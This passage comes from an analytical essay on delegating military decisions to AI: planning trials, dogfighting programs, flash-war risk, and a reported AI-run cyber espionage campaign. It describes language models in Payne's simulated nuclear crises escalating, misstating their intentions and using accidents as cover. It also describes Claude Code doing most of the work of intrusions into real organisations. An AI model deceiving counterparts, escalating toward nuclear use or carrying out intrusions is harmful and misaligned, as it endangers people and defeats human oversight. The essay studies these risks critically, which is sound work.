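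The task in DASH 3, in September, was to build a fuller plan. For example, a bomber might have several routes to a target, each needing different refuelling, surveillance and protection from air defences. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

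### What the comparison leaves out

Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the human participants had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked without the classified networks and data they normally use.

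People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, and people often forgot parts of it under pressure. But the company behind the 97 per cent result had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a real battle, someone would have to keep doing that work as new information arrived.

Comparing the best of several tools with typical staff also favours the software. If six equally good tools each produced valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and graders scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the six scores would average about 89 per cent through luck alone. Such luck could not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but it could make the winning tool look better than it is. The Air Force has not published the full data, so outsiders cannot work out how large the effect was.

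The simulation mostly left out weather. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The mistake Claude described in DASH 2 involved weather, so leaving it out may have removed one of the conditions in which the software does badly. The published accounts also do not describe an enemy who changed tactics in response to the plans. A plan can be valid when graded and fail an hour later because the enemy has moved, which is why Goldfarb and Lindsay expect clever adversaries to change the problem once AI can solve it.

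None of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. In the Air Force's framework, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

### How checking reduces the gain

Claude concluded from DASH 2 that a person would have to check the AI's plans for the foreseeable future. Claude's figures are 5.33 minutes for people to write a plan and 0.013 minutes for the software. If every plan also takes *t* minutes to check, the AI is (5.33 + t)/(0.013 + t) times as fast. If staff check their own plans while writing them, *t* applies only to the AI's plans and the gain is smaller.

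| Time to check one plan | AI's speed advantage if all plans need checking | AI's speed advantage if only AI plans need checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 times | 400 times |
| 30 seconds | 11 times | 10 times |
| 2 minutes | 3.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |

The middle column is probably closer to the truth, because only 48 per cent of people's plans in DASH 3 were valid. Subtle errors take longer to find than obvious ones, so the lower rows may be more realistic than the row for a 30-second check.

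The amount of output makes checking harder. Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. At 30 seconds per solution, one officer would need more than 50 hours to check one company's output. The software ranked its solutions, so an officer could check just the few ranked highest. But the ranking would then determine which options the officer considered, and the officer would probably miss a good option ranked 200th.

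If a person checks each AI plan for two minutes, human work accounts for more than 99 per cent of the time each plan takes, so advocates of delegation could reasonably call the human the bottleneck. But planning is only part of the time between sighting a target and hitting it, and DASH did not measure the rest. Much military planning is also slower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that deliberate planning for daily air sorties follows a 72-hour cycle. Nineteen minutes is less than half of one per cent of that. AI might shorten the cycle too, but only by speeding up many steps.

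### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tasks from the three sprints in an experiment called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons for the job, and a third added the support needed to carry out the attack. The tools came from different companies, and Air Force software passed information between the tools. This arrangement is close to Drexler's idea of many AI services that each do a bounded job.

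*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tools, the team completed five or six in the same time, about one every ten minutes. This is one officer's estimate, and the team had had a week to practise. It may still be a better guide to the practical benefit than the 400-fold figure, because it includes the time people spent using the software. The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

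Ohlund also explained that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation. The manager prepares options for a commander who has that authority, and MASH sped up that preparation. Faster software would not shorten the wait for a commander who was busy or undecided.

Errors can build up when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. If each of the 13 steps in the Air Force's framework were 97 per cent reliable, only 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors. A high score on one step is therefore weak evidence for letting software run the whole sequence. A person who catches mistakes between steps can stop them from building up.

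A later DASH event in 2026 addressed some of the earlier gaps. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, by Henley, reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement while crews were working and included problems of geography and logistics. Ohlund said the work focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley gives no performance figures, so it is unclear whether the tools kept their advantage on these harder problems. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, calls AI's promise for the US armed services huge but finds that some early results have fallen short of the hype.

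### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent claim

Thunderforge applies AI agents to much larger plans. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead the project, with help from Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril, as Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) explains how the system is meant to work. A planner asks a question in ordinary language, and agents send it to simulators that model the physics of a campaign. The agents read the results and write a report. Other agents can change the assumptions and start more simulations without a specialist directing each run. Within the simulation, the agents work at close to level 4, in which a machine pursues an objective over many steps. But they change nothing outside the simulation,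 and people still choose between the plans, so the system as a whole works at level 3.

As with picking the best of six tools, the plan that scores best across thousands of simulations may not be the best plan. The simulator may have underestimated the enemy in the situation the plan depends on. The more plans the agents try, the more likely they are to find one that exploits such an error. A planner who knows the region may recognise the mistake, which is a reason to keep people involved even when simulations run quickly.

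Scale AI says a plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years, and hopes Thunderforge will cut the time needed to test courses of action from weeks or months to hours or days. People can easily keep up with decisions at that pace, so the project is better evidence that armed forces want to reduce slow staff work than that combat has become too fast for people. Plans that update themselves from live sensor data were still a future possibility when Scale AI published the paper in January 2026.

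The project's best-known result, a 36 per cent gain in speed, has been publicised mainly by the supplier, Scale AI. Its e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promoted on the Defense One website, advertises a cut of that size in strategic and operational planning time. A news summary, *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), makes the narrower claim that teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. It attributes this finding to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". The summary also describes Scale AI's e-book, so the two accounts may not be independent.

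Neither account names the tester, and the summary omits the number of teams and the method for judging quality. The control groups are encouraging because they would rule out some of the problems in DASH, but without the original test the figure is still an advertising claim.

Mission analysis is also only one of the seven steps in US joint planning. In this step, a staff works out what its orders require, what resources it has and what could go wrong. If the step took a seventh of the planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent would shorten the whole process by about 5 per cent. The promised cut in total planning time would need similar savings in the other steps.

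### A published test of mission analysis

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college that compared 14 students working in the usual way with two students who built AI agents on Palantir software. One agent handled the overall orders and resources, another analysed the enemy and terrain, and a third combined their work. A fourth agent, added later, turned the results into a briefing.

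The large group took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. That is a 60 per cent saving in time and a much larger one in labour, from about 70 person-hours to four. An army short of staff officers would have a good reason to use the agents even if it did not need to plan faster.

The AI briefing was of mixed quality. Weist and Kepley judged it 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The AI also left out risk assessments because its instructions did not require them, but its problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The scale treated the human briefing as 100 per cent, so the AI could not earn extra credit for doing better.

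This was a single comparison between two groups, and it used models similar to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed. Current agents might well produce the missing maps. The missing risk assessments are a more lasting problem, because even a capable agent may do only what it is told. The Army is working on better ways to instruct agents. Leaders using its planning tool, COA-GPT, can draw on a shared map to show what they want, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

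### Agents that look for targets

Agent Network, the Department of War's targeting system, goes further by searching for things that may need a decision. Its agents monitor intelligence continuously, so it could operate over a long horizon even though commanders still choose every target. The Department of War promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but its announcement included no results.

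Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports doubts about whether such agents are reliable. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or fragment it produces, so some tasks are too complex for it to do correctly. His argument applies best to a model that works alone and gives a short answer. An agent can spend longer on a problem or pass the calculation to an ordinary program, as Thunderforge does with simulators. Sikka's limit then matters less, though the answer can still be wrong.

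Many offices are letting people build their own agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work directly on Agent Network, told Defense One that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge. A commander might check every target and still not know which agents found it or what they had ignored. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, adds that agents will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators feel comfortable with them.

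Scale AI's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) argues that having people review every piece of data creates a "fatal bottleneck", and that commanders should set the intent and supervise, approving fewer individual steps. It does not measure what this would gain. *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a later Scale AI paper for European readers, is more cautious. It would for now let agents act on their own authority only when the action is urgent but reversible, such as redirecting a surveillance aircraft, and would keep human approval for operational tasking and strikes.

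A mistaken surveillance order is easier to undo than a mistaken strike, so surveillance is a sensible place to start delegating. An agent's surveillance orders would still affect later decisions. If an agent moves the only available drone away from a bridge, a commander choosing between plans may not learn that enemy vehicles have crossed it.

### Dogfighting

A machine's speed is hardest for people to match in air combat. In August 2020 the US research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams fought simulated gun battles in F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none.

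Heron had trained its program by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that leads to success over many simulated fights. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft might not have. The program also took head-on shots that safety rules discourage in training. A human pilot might therefore have done better under different rules or against a program with less perfect sensors, but the result showed that a machine could win a contest of fast, precise flying without human help.

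DARPA and the Air Force then moved from simulations to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI agents first controlled the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not disclose who won. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

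These machines made long sequences of decisions, each depending on the last. If a program adjusts its controls ten times a second, it makes 1,200 adjustments in a two-minute fight. But the number of steps alone doesn't show how goal-directed a system is. An agent that changes a supply route three times in a week has to balance fuel, vehicles and safety, while the dogfighting program pursues one narrow goal, as AlphaGo did. People had also chosen the opponent and the kind of fight. The trials therefore tested level 2, in which a machine makes choices within one task.

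Most of the planning had already happened during training. This fits the argument that demand for very fast reactions is more likely to produce systems with trained reflexes than agents that pursue objectives for days.

Through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the Air Force wants uncrewed jets to fly beside piloted fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in 2025. Up to six designs could move ahead in the next round, and concept refinement may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

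These aircraft will decide more or less for themselves depending on the orders their pilots give. An order to follow the pilot and watch a sector gives a wingman choices within one task. An order to protect the bombers until they are home could require it to choose between threats, save fuel and coordinate with other wingmen for hours, especially if jamming cut it off from the pilot. That would be close to level 4, but it would be needed more because of the mission's length and the loss of contact than because of the speed of a dogfight.

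The unit testing how to use the aircraft is also adopting an agentic tool for work on the ground. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is helping the unit add ARCADE, an AI assistant that analyses missions flown by people and autonomous aircraft so that crews can discuss them afterwards. Debriefings don't require split-second replies, so here too the agent is attractive because it helps with analysis.

### What the trials delegated

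The planning trials all tested level 3, and the dogfights tested level 2. They differ most clearly in when a person makes a decision.

| Trial or system | What the machine did | Level | Where a person decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | Proposed actions, weapons or plans | 3 | After each set of proposals |
| MASH | Combined three planning tasks | 3 | Before anyone carried out a plan |
| Thunderforge | Ran simulations and helped to develop plans | 3, but close to 4 inside the simulation | When choosing a plan |
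| Staff college experiment | Drafted a mission analysis | 3 | When setting up the agents and checking their work |
| Agent Network | Searches intelligence and offers targeting options | 3 | At every choice of target |
| AlphaDogfight and X-62A | Flew a single fight | 2 | Before the fight, with safety pilots on the X-62A |

None of the published results measures the benefit of removing human approval. DASH 1 compared people working alone with people using AI, which can show that the tools help but not that people should stop checking the tools' output. AlphaDogfight compared a machine with a pilot, but did not include a machine that needed a person's approval. Including one would have been of little use, because nobody would propose that a person approve each turn of an aircraft in a dogfight.

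To measure the value of having crews approve plans, the Air Force could give two groups of crews the same tools and have them fight an enemy who adapts. One group would approve each plan, while the other would let the software carry out its plans immediately. The Air Force would have to record mistakes and the outcome of the battle as well as time, since removing a check almost always saves time.

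MASH could provide a rough upper limit on that saving. If Sochia's team took ten minutes over each tasking and spent eight of them checking the software's work, removing the checks could make the team five times as fast. If checking took only two minutes, the team would be 25 per cent faster without it.

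## Flash war in market history and simulated crises

The planning trials measured how quickly one side could produce plans when the other side had no machines planning in reply. Paul Scharre's flash war argument is about what happens when both sides have fast machines that respond to each other.

### How a flash war would start

Scharre made the argument briefly in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and at more length in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The argument starts from the speed race between rivals. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

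When the two automated forces then meet, each side has tested its own systems, but neither knows how they will interact with the enemy's. One side's machines react to a movement or a shot, the other side's machines react to that reaction, and the fighting escalates before anyone can step in. None of the machines has to malfunction for this to happen. CNAS (2021) warns that even AI systems that are robust, secure and working properly could make relations between states less stable.

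An exchange of fire grows if each side answers with more than it received, and the speed of the replies determines how far it grows before people can intervene. Suppose each side answers with one and a half times the fire it received. The tenth reply is then about 58 times as large as the first shot. If each reply takes two seconds, the exchange reaches that size in 20 seconds. If each reply takes an hour, commanders have ten hours to notice and stop it. But if each side answers with only 80 per cent of what it received, the tenth reply is about a tenth of the first shot, however fast the machines are.

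One side can sometimes stop an exchange of fire from growing, even if the other side keeps escalating. If one force replies with 1.5 times the fire it receives and the other with 0.6 times, each full round is 0.9 times as large as the one before. The cautious side does, however, take more fire than it returns.

The rule in this example is a single multiplication and involves no plan, so a flash war could happen between machines that only give fixed responses. The flash war argument is a good reason to worry about speed, but it gives no reason to expect agentic AI. Speed alone is also not enough to cause a flash war, because the machines must return fire automatically. Two ships that each carried a Phalanx could not start a flash war with those guns while the guns fired only at incoming missiles, since shooting down a missile sends nothing back at the enemy.

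More capable systems could make a flash war less likely or more likely. Scharre points out that a government can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and the officer will roughly understand what that means. A machine following fixed rules will not, so fear of flash war might even lead armed forces to buy machines with more judgement. But the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that a system built to maximise the chance of winning may calculate that escalation is its best immediate move. Such escalation would be strategic and could happen at any speed.

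### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's model for a flash war is the "flash crash", when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a study of individual trade records, quotes the official report by the staffs of the two US market regulators. According to that report, a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The group's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

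That rule made the program sell more when others traded more. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program following the rule sells 900 in the next. If volume rises to 80,000, it sells 7,200, even if the price is collapsing and much of the volume is other programs trading the same contracts back and forth. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

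High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the futures being sold. As buyers became scarce, these traders sold too, often taking the last offers to buy at each price before slower traders could. By 2:45:28 the futures had fallen 5.1 per cent, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

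Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law instead calls the traders' algorithms the primary drivers. The trade records better support the more limited claim. The fastest programs amplified a shock that began when people gave a large order to a cruder program that ignored the price. A human or machine seller with better judgement might have waited when it saw the price falling.

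At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safety system halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the futures rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group, which owns the exchange, observed that the futures stopped falling at the pause while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept dropping. The contrast between the two markets is reasonable evidence that the pause helped, though CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard.

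A pause on only one exchange helped individual shares much less. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but according to CME Group, orders then moved to other venues that may not have coordinated with the exchange. More than two minutes after the pause in futures ended, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent.

### Why a pause works better in a market

The futures pause worked partly because the companies behind the index were worth about as much at 2:45 as they had been at 2:30. Once trading stopped, buyers could see that prices were low and come back. A five-second pause in a missile exchange would not restore the ships a side had already lost. That side would still have a reason to retaliate, and it could use the pause to aim.

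Markets can also undo some of the damage. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from the market, but no authority can reverse the sinking of a ship. Even in a market, a short pause works only for some kinds of fall. Members of a committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short if major news moved prices, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In war the equivalent of major news is a real attack, and both sides would still know it had happened after a pause.

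Kirilenko and colleagues recommend that exchanges follow a pause with a coordinated reopening, so that traders return together under known rules instead of racing to get in first. A pause between enemies would need something similar, such as an agreement on where ships and drones must be when it ends. Otherwise both sides would have a reason to fire as soon as the pause ended.

### Circuit breakers between enemies

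An exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through its computers, but enemies share no such system. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes to solve this problem by treaty. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on things like the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use, and build a circuit breaker into all their military AI. If the measure rose too fast, autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

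The proposal has a serious weakness, which it partly acknowledges. If an aggressor lands troops on an island in the first hour and the defender's counterattack pushes the measure over the limit, the pause protects the aggressor's gains. The proposal would let defenders respond proportionately during a pause, but both sides would probably describe their own fire as a proportionate response.

The proposal cites the treaty body for chemical weapons as a precedent. But inspectors can count and destroy chemical stockpiles, whereas a government might switch off circuit breaker software minutes before a war. The treaty would also have to cover nearly every country. In 2010, orders moved from the exchange that had slowed trading to venues that had not. A war could likewise continue through an ally outside the treaty, or through weapons that people aim themselves.

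A hotline, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, is far too slow to interrupt a 20-second exchange. It might prevent a second exchange by letting one government explain that the first was an accident. But an aggressor would also want its attack to look like an accident, so the other government would need a reason to believe the explanation.

A force can also limit its own weapons without an agreement with the enemy. It might let an automated battery fire 20 missiles at enemy launchers and then require a person's approval for more. This would stop the battery from sustaining a runaway exchange. An enemy who learned the limit could try to exhaust it, but this would do less harm if the limit covered only return fire and not defensive interceptors. This seems more practical than a treaty because it does not depend on the enemy's honesty. It would work best if both sides did it, although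 in the arithmetic above one cautious side can be enough.

Human review can act as a pause if there is time for it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Scharre writes that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Petrov called the radar stations, which saw nothing, and reported a malfunction. A machine programmed to treat five detections as an attack would not have checked with the radar stations first.

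Governments can gain more time for such calls by making their forces harder to destroy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its nuclear forces to survive can wait for the radar stations to confirm an attack, rather than launch on warning for fear of losing them. Submarines that an enemy cannot find may therefore do more to prevent a nuclear flash war than any software limit, but they would not slow down a drone fight over a strait.

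Work on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons, which are steps that rivals take to reduce mistrust, started late. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on these measures. One participant thought that attendees had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone ever had before.

### RAND's wargame

The research organisation RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. The players had autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate actions escalated the conflict more than the players intended.

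The players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve, a reason to delegate that has nothing to do with reaction times. Signalling this way is dangerous because it removes the people who could stop an exchange. As with the automatic weapons in Horowitz's imagined Cuban blockade, it also works only if the rival believes the signal. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

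RAND described the study as exploratory. A wargame can reveal a path to escalation that planners had not considered, but it cannot show how likely that path is. The players also made their choices knowing that no one would die. The game is still closer to Scharre's argument than the later experiments with language models are, because the escalation was unintended and the machines' speed contributed to it.

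### Early tests of language models

AI might also escalate a crisis by giving people bad advice. One common fear about military AI, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, is that defence planners could rely on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines a system that reports Russian tanks entering the Suwałki Gap, the land corridor between Poland and Lithuania, and offers several responses. A commander with only minutes to choose might simply trust it.

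*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies of how language models behave in a crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The participants had to decide how to use a new weapon that could fire automatically, and then how to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the crisis, and failed to account properly for differences between opponents.

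These studies are now mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have replaced the ones they tested. Payne also objects that such studies usually ask for a single decision or use very simple scoring, so the players cannot build a reputation or learn about their opponents.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London therefore had models play much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War.

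On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, wrote a statement of what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the statement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that would raise it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

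| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, after accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The wins exclude the games that models played against themselves. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Eight of the 30 actions involved conceding something, and no model chose any of them.

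Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training, or concern about reputation, may have made the models avoid them. The game's scoring is a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour. A side that chose a milder action than its rival usually lost territory, and civilian deaths did not count against the winner. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win. Real leaders would consider a nuclear war a disaster even if they gained territory.

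The instructions also encouraged aggression. They described one leader as cunning and unpredictable, and some of Gemini's comments about using its unpredictability as a tool closely match that description. One scenario included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

Each model played both leaders under the same rules, so the rules and instructions do not explain the differences between models. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats and posturing. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns and Gemini's in nine. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had also found Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's cooperative. A government's choice of supplier could therefore make a crisis more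 or less dangerous.

### Deadlines, accidents and runaway reactions

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where all-out war scores 1,000, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It won six of its 12 games against other models, all in the eight with deadlines. If the wins had been distributed at random, the chance of this would be about 3 per cent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

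Payne attributes this to time pressure, but the deadline was a number of turns, and the rules didn't make the last turn any faster than the first. The likely cause was a change in incentives. On the last turn, restraint can no longer lead to a better result later in the game, as it might on turn 5, and just confirms a defeat. Testing whether speed makes models more aggressive would require giving them less time or computing power for each decision while keeping everything else the same.

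The accidents are closer to what Scharre describes. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and accidents raised both to the maximum. It had already escalated so far that a random error of a few steps was enough to cause a catastrophe. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these final jumps as choices, but the main text explains them in more detail.

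The models also reacted strongly to each other. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The exchange was slow enough to stop, since play halted after every turn and both models wrote out their reasons before moving again. They had, in effect, a circuit breaker on every move, yet they kept escalating. A pause can help people who want to stop a runaway exchange, but it does little when the players think escalating is the way to win.

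### Deception and planning across turns

These games are better evidence about goal-directedness than about flash war. Each model pursued an objective over many turns without human approval, which is level 4 delegation inside a simulation. Payne argues that the models deceived their rivals to achieve it. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its stated intentions 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases, and at high levels in 60 per cent. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it when they rose.

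The rules make that harder to establish. A model saw its rival's statement only on the following turn, when it could also see what the rival had done. A false statement therefore could not mislead the rival about the move that went with it. It could work only by shaping the rival's expectations over several turns. Claude may have planned that, but a model that simply described its actions as milder than they were would produce similar figures.

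GPT-5.2 is also a doubtful example. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then chose the expanded nuclear campaign on turn 19. Payne writes that it exploited its reputation for restraint, but allows that the deadline alone may have caused the change. Its stated intention on that turn matched its action, so it was honest by the study's own measure.

The models' responses to accidents are better evidence. After one of its own accidents, Claude reasoned that the rival would not know it was unintended, and that the accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. In another game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident might have made it look willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could use this impression. Both models found ways to make unplanned events serve their objectives, which a fixed rule would not do.

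Payne's software gave the models a lot of help with planning. It kept a record of earlier moves, prompted the models to assess the rival's credibility every turn, and passed each assessment on to the next stage of the decision. A military planning agent could have similar support, so this does not make the behaviour unrealistic, but the same models might plan less well without it. The models' written reasons also do not always explain their choices. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was losing it territory, but continued to hold back.

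## Cyber operations as a test of machine-speed conflict

Payne's models fought simulated, turn-based wars, but AI agents already operate against real targets in computer networks. Conditions there support each step of the argument that the need for speed leads to agentic AI. Software can probe a system, read the reply and try something else within milliseconds, so no person could approve each exchange. An intrusion takes many steps, each depending on the result of the previous one. The intruding software may also be unable to contact its operator, because the target network has no outside connection or because sending messages would reveal the intrusion. If the need for speed leads armed forces to delegate whole objectives to AI in any domain, it should do so in cyber operations.

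A fixed program can sometimes work even in these conditions. Stuxnet, the software discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had to run on machines cut off from the internet. It carried its own instructions and needed no agent, because its developers knew in detail the equipment it would target. An agent becomes useful when the attacker does not know the network in advance.

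### Two automated contests

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven automatic systems received unfamiliar programs, looked for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. They did this for 96 rounds without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against 14 teams of human hackers and finished last.

DARPA's scoring penalised repairs, because repairing a program took it offline for a round, in which it scored nothing. In other rounds, a working program scored twice as much if no rival had broken into it. Suppose a rival successfully attacks a flaw every round. Leaving the flaw alone scores 1 point a round, while repairing it scores 0 in the first round and 2 in each later one, so the repair gains points only if at least three rounds remain, including the one spent on the repair. If no rival ever finds the flaw,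 the repair loses 2 points. The systems had to make such choices for hours, so they were handling long tasks years before language models could do similar work. But they competed on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had designed for the contest, and their programmers knew the scoring rules in advance.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software and allowed teams to build their systems around language models. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

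DARPA's 2025 contest tested whether machines could do skilled work that people had no time for, whereas in 2016 it had tested whether they could fight each other. Nobody was attacking the programs during the 2025 contest, so the systems did not need to react to an enemy. Forty-five minutes was quick for a software repair, though it would be very slow in a machine-speed duel. The systems were valuable mainly because much open-source software depends on a few volunteers who cannot check all of it.

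### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI agent in a real state operation. The company detected the operation in September 2025 and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

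Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They decided when the agent could move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether it could use stolen passwords to go further, and what data it should take. Between those decisions, the agent mapped networks, found flaws and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It kept track of its progress across sessions that spanned several days. This is level 4 delegation with a few points that required human approval.

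At its peak the agent made several requests a second, which no human hacker could match. The operators got that speed without giving up control. In the report's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of taking data from a database, the figures were two to six hours and five to 20 minutes. Even with the shortest agent time and the longest operator time, the operator accounted for only 14 per cent of the total in either example. Removing the approvals would have saved at most that share of the time, unless the agent often had to wait for an operator to return.

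The arrangement saved far more labour. If all 30 intrusions had run their full course with five decisions each, the operators would have made 150 decisions. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, which one person could do in a week. A human team would have needed much longer to do the reconnaissance and analysis.

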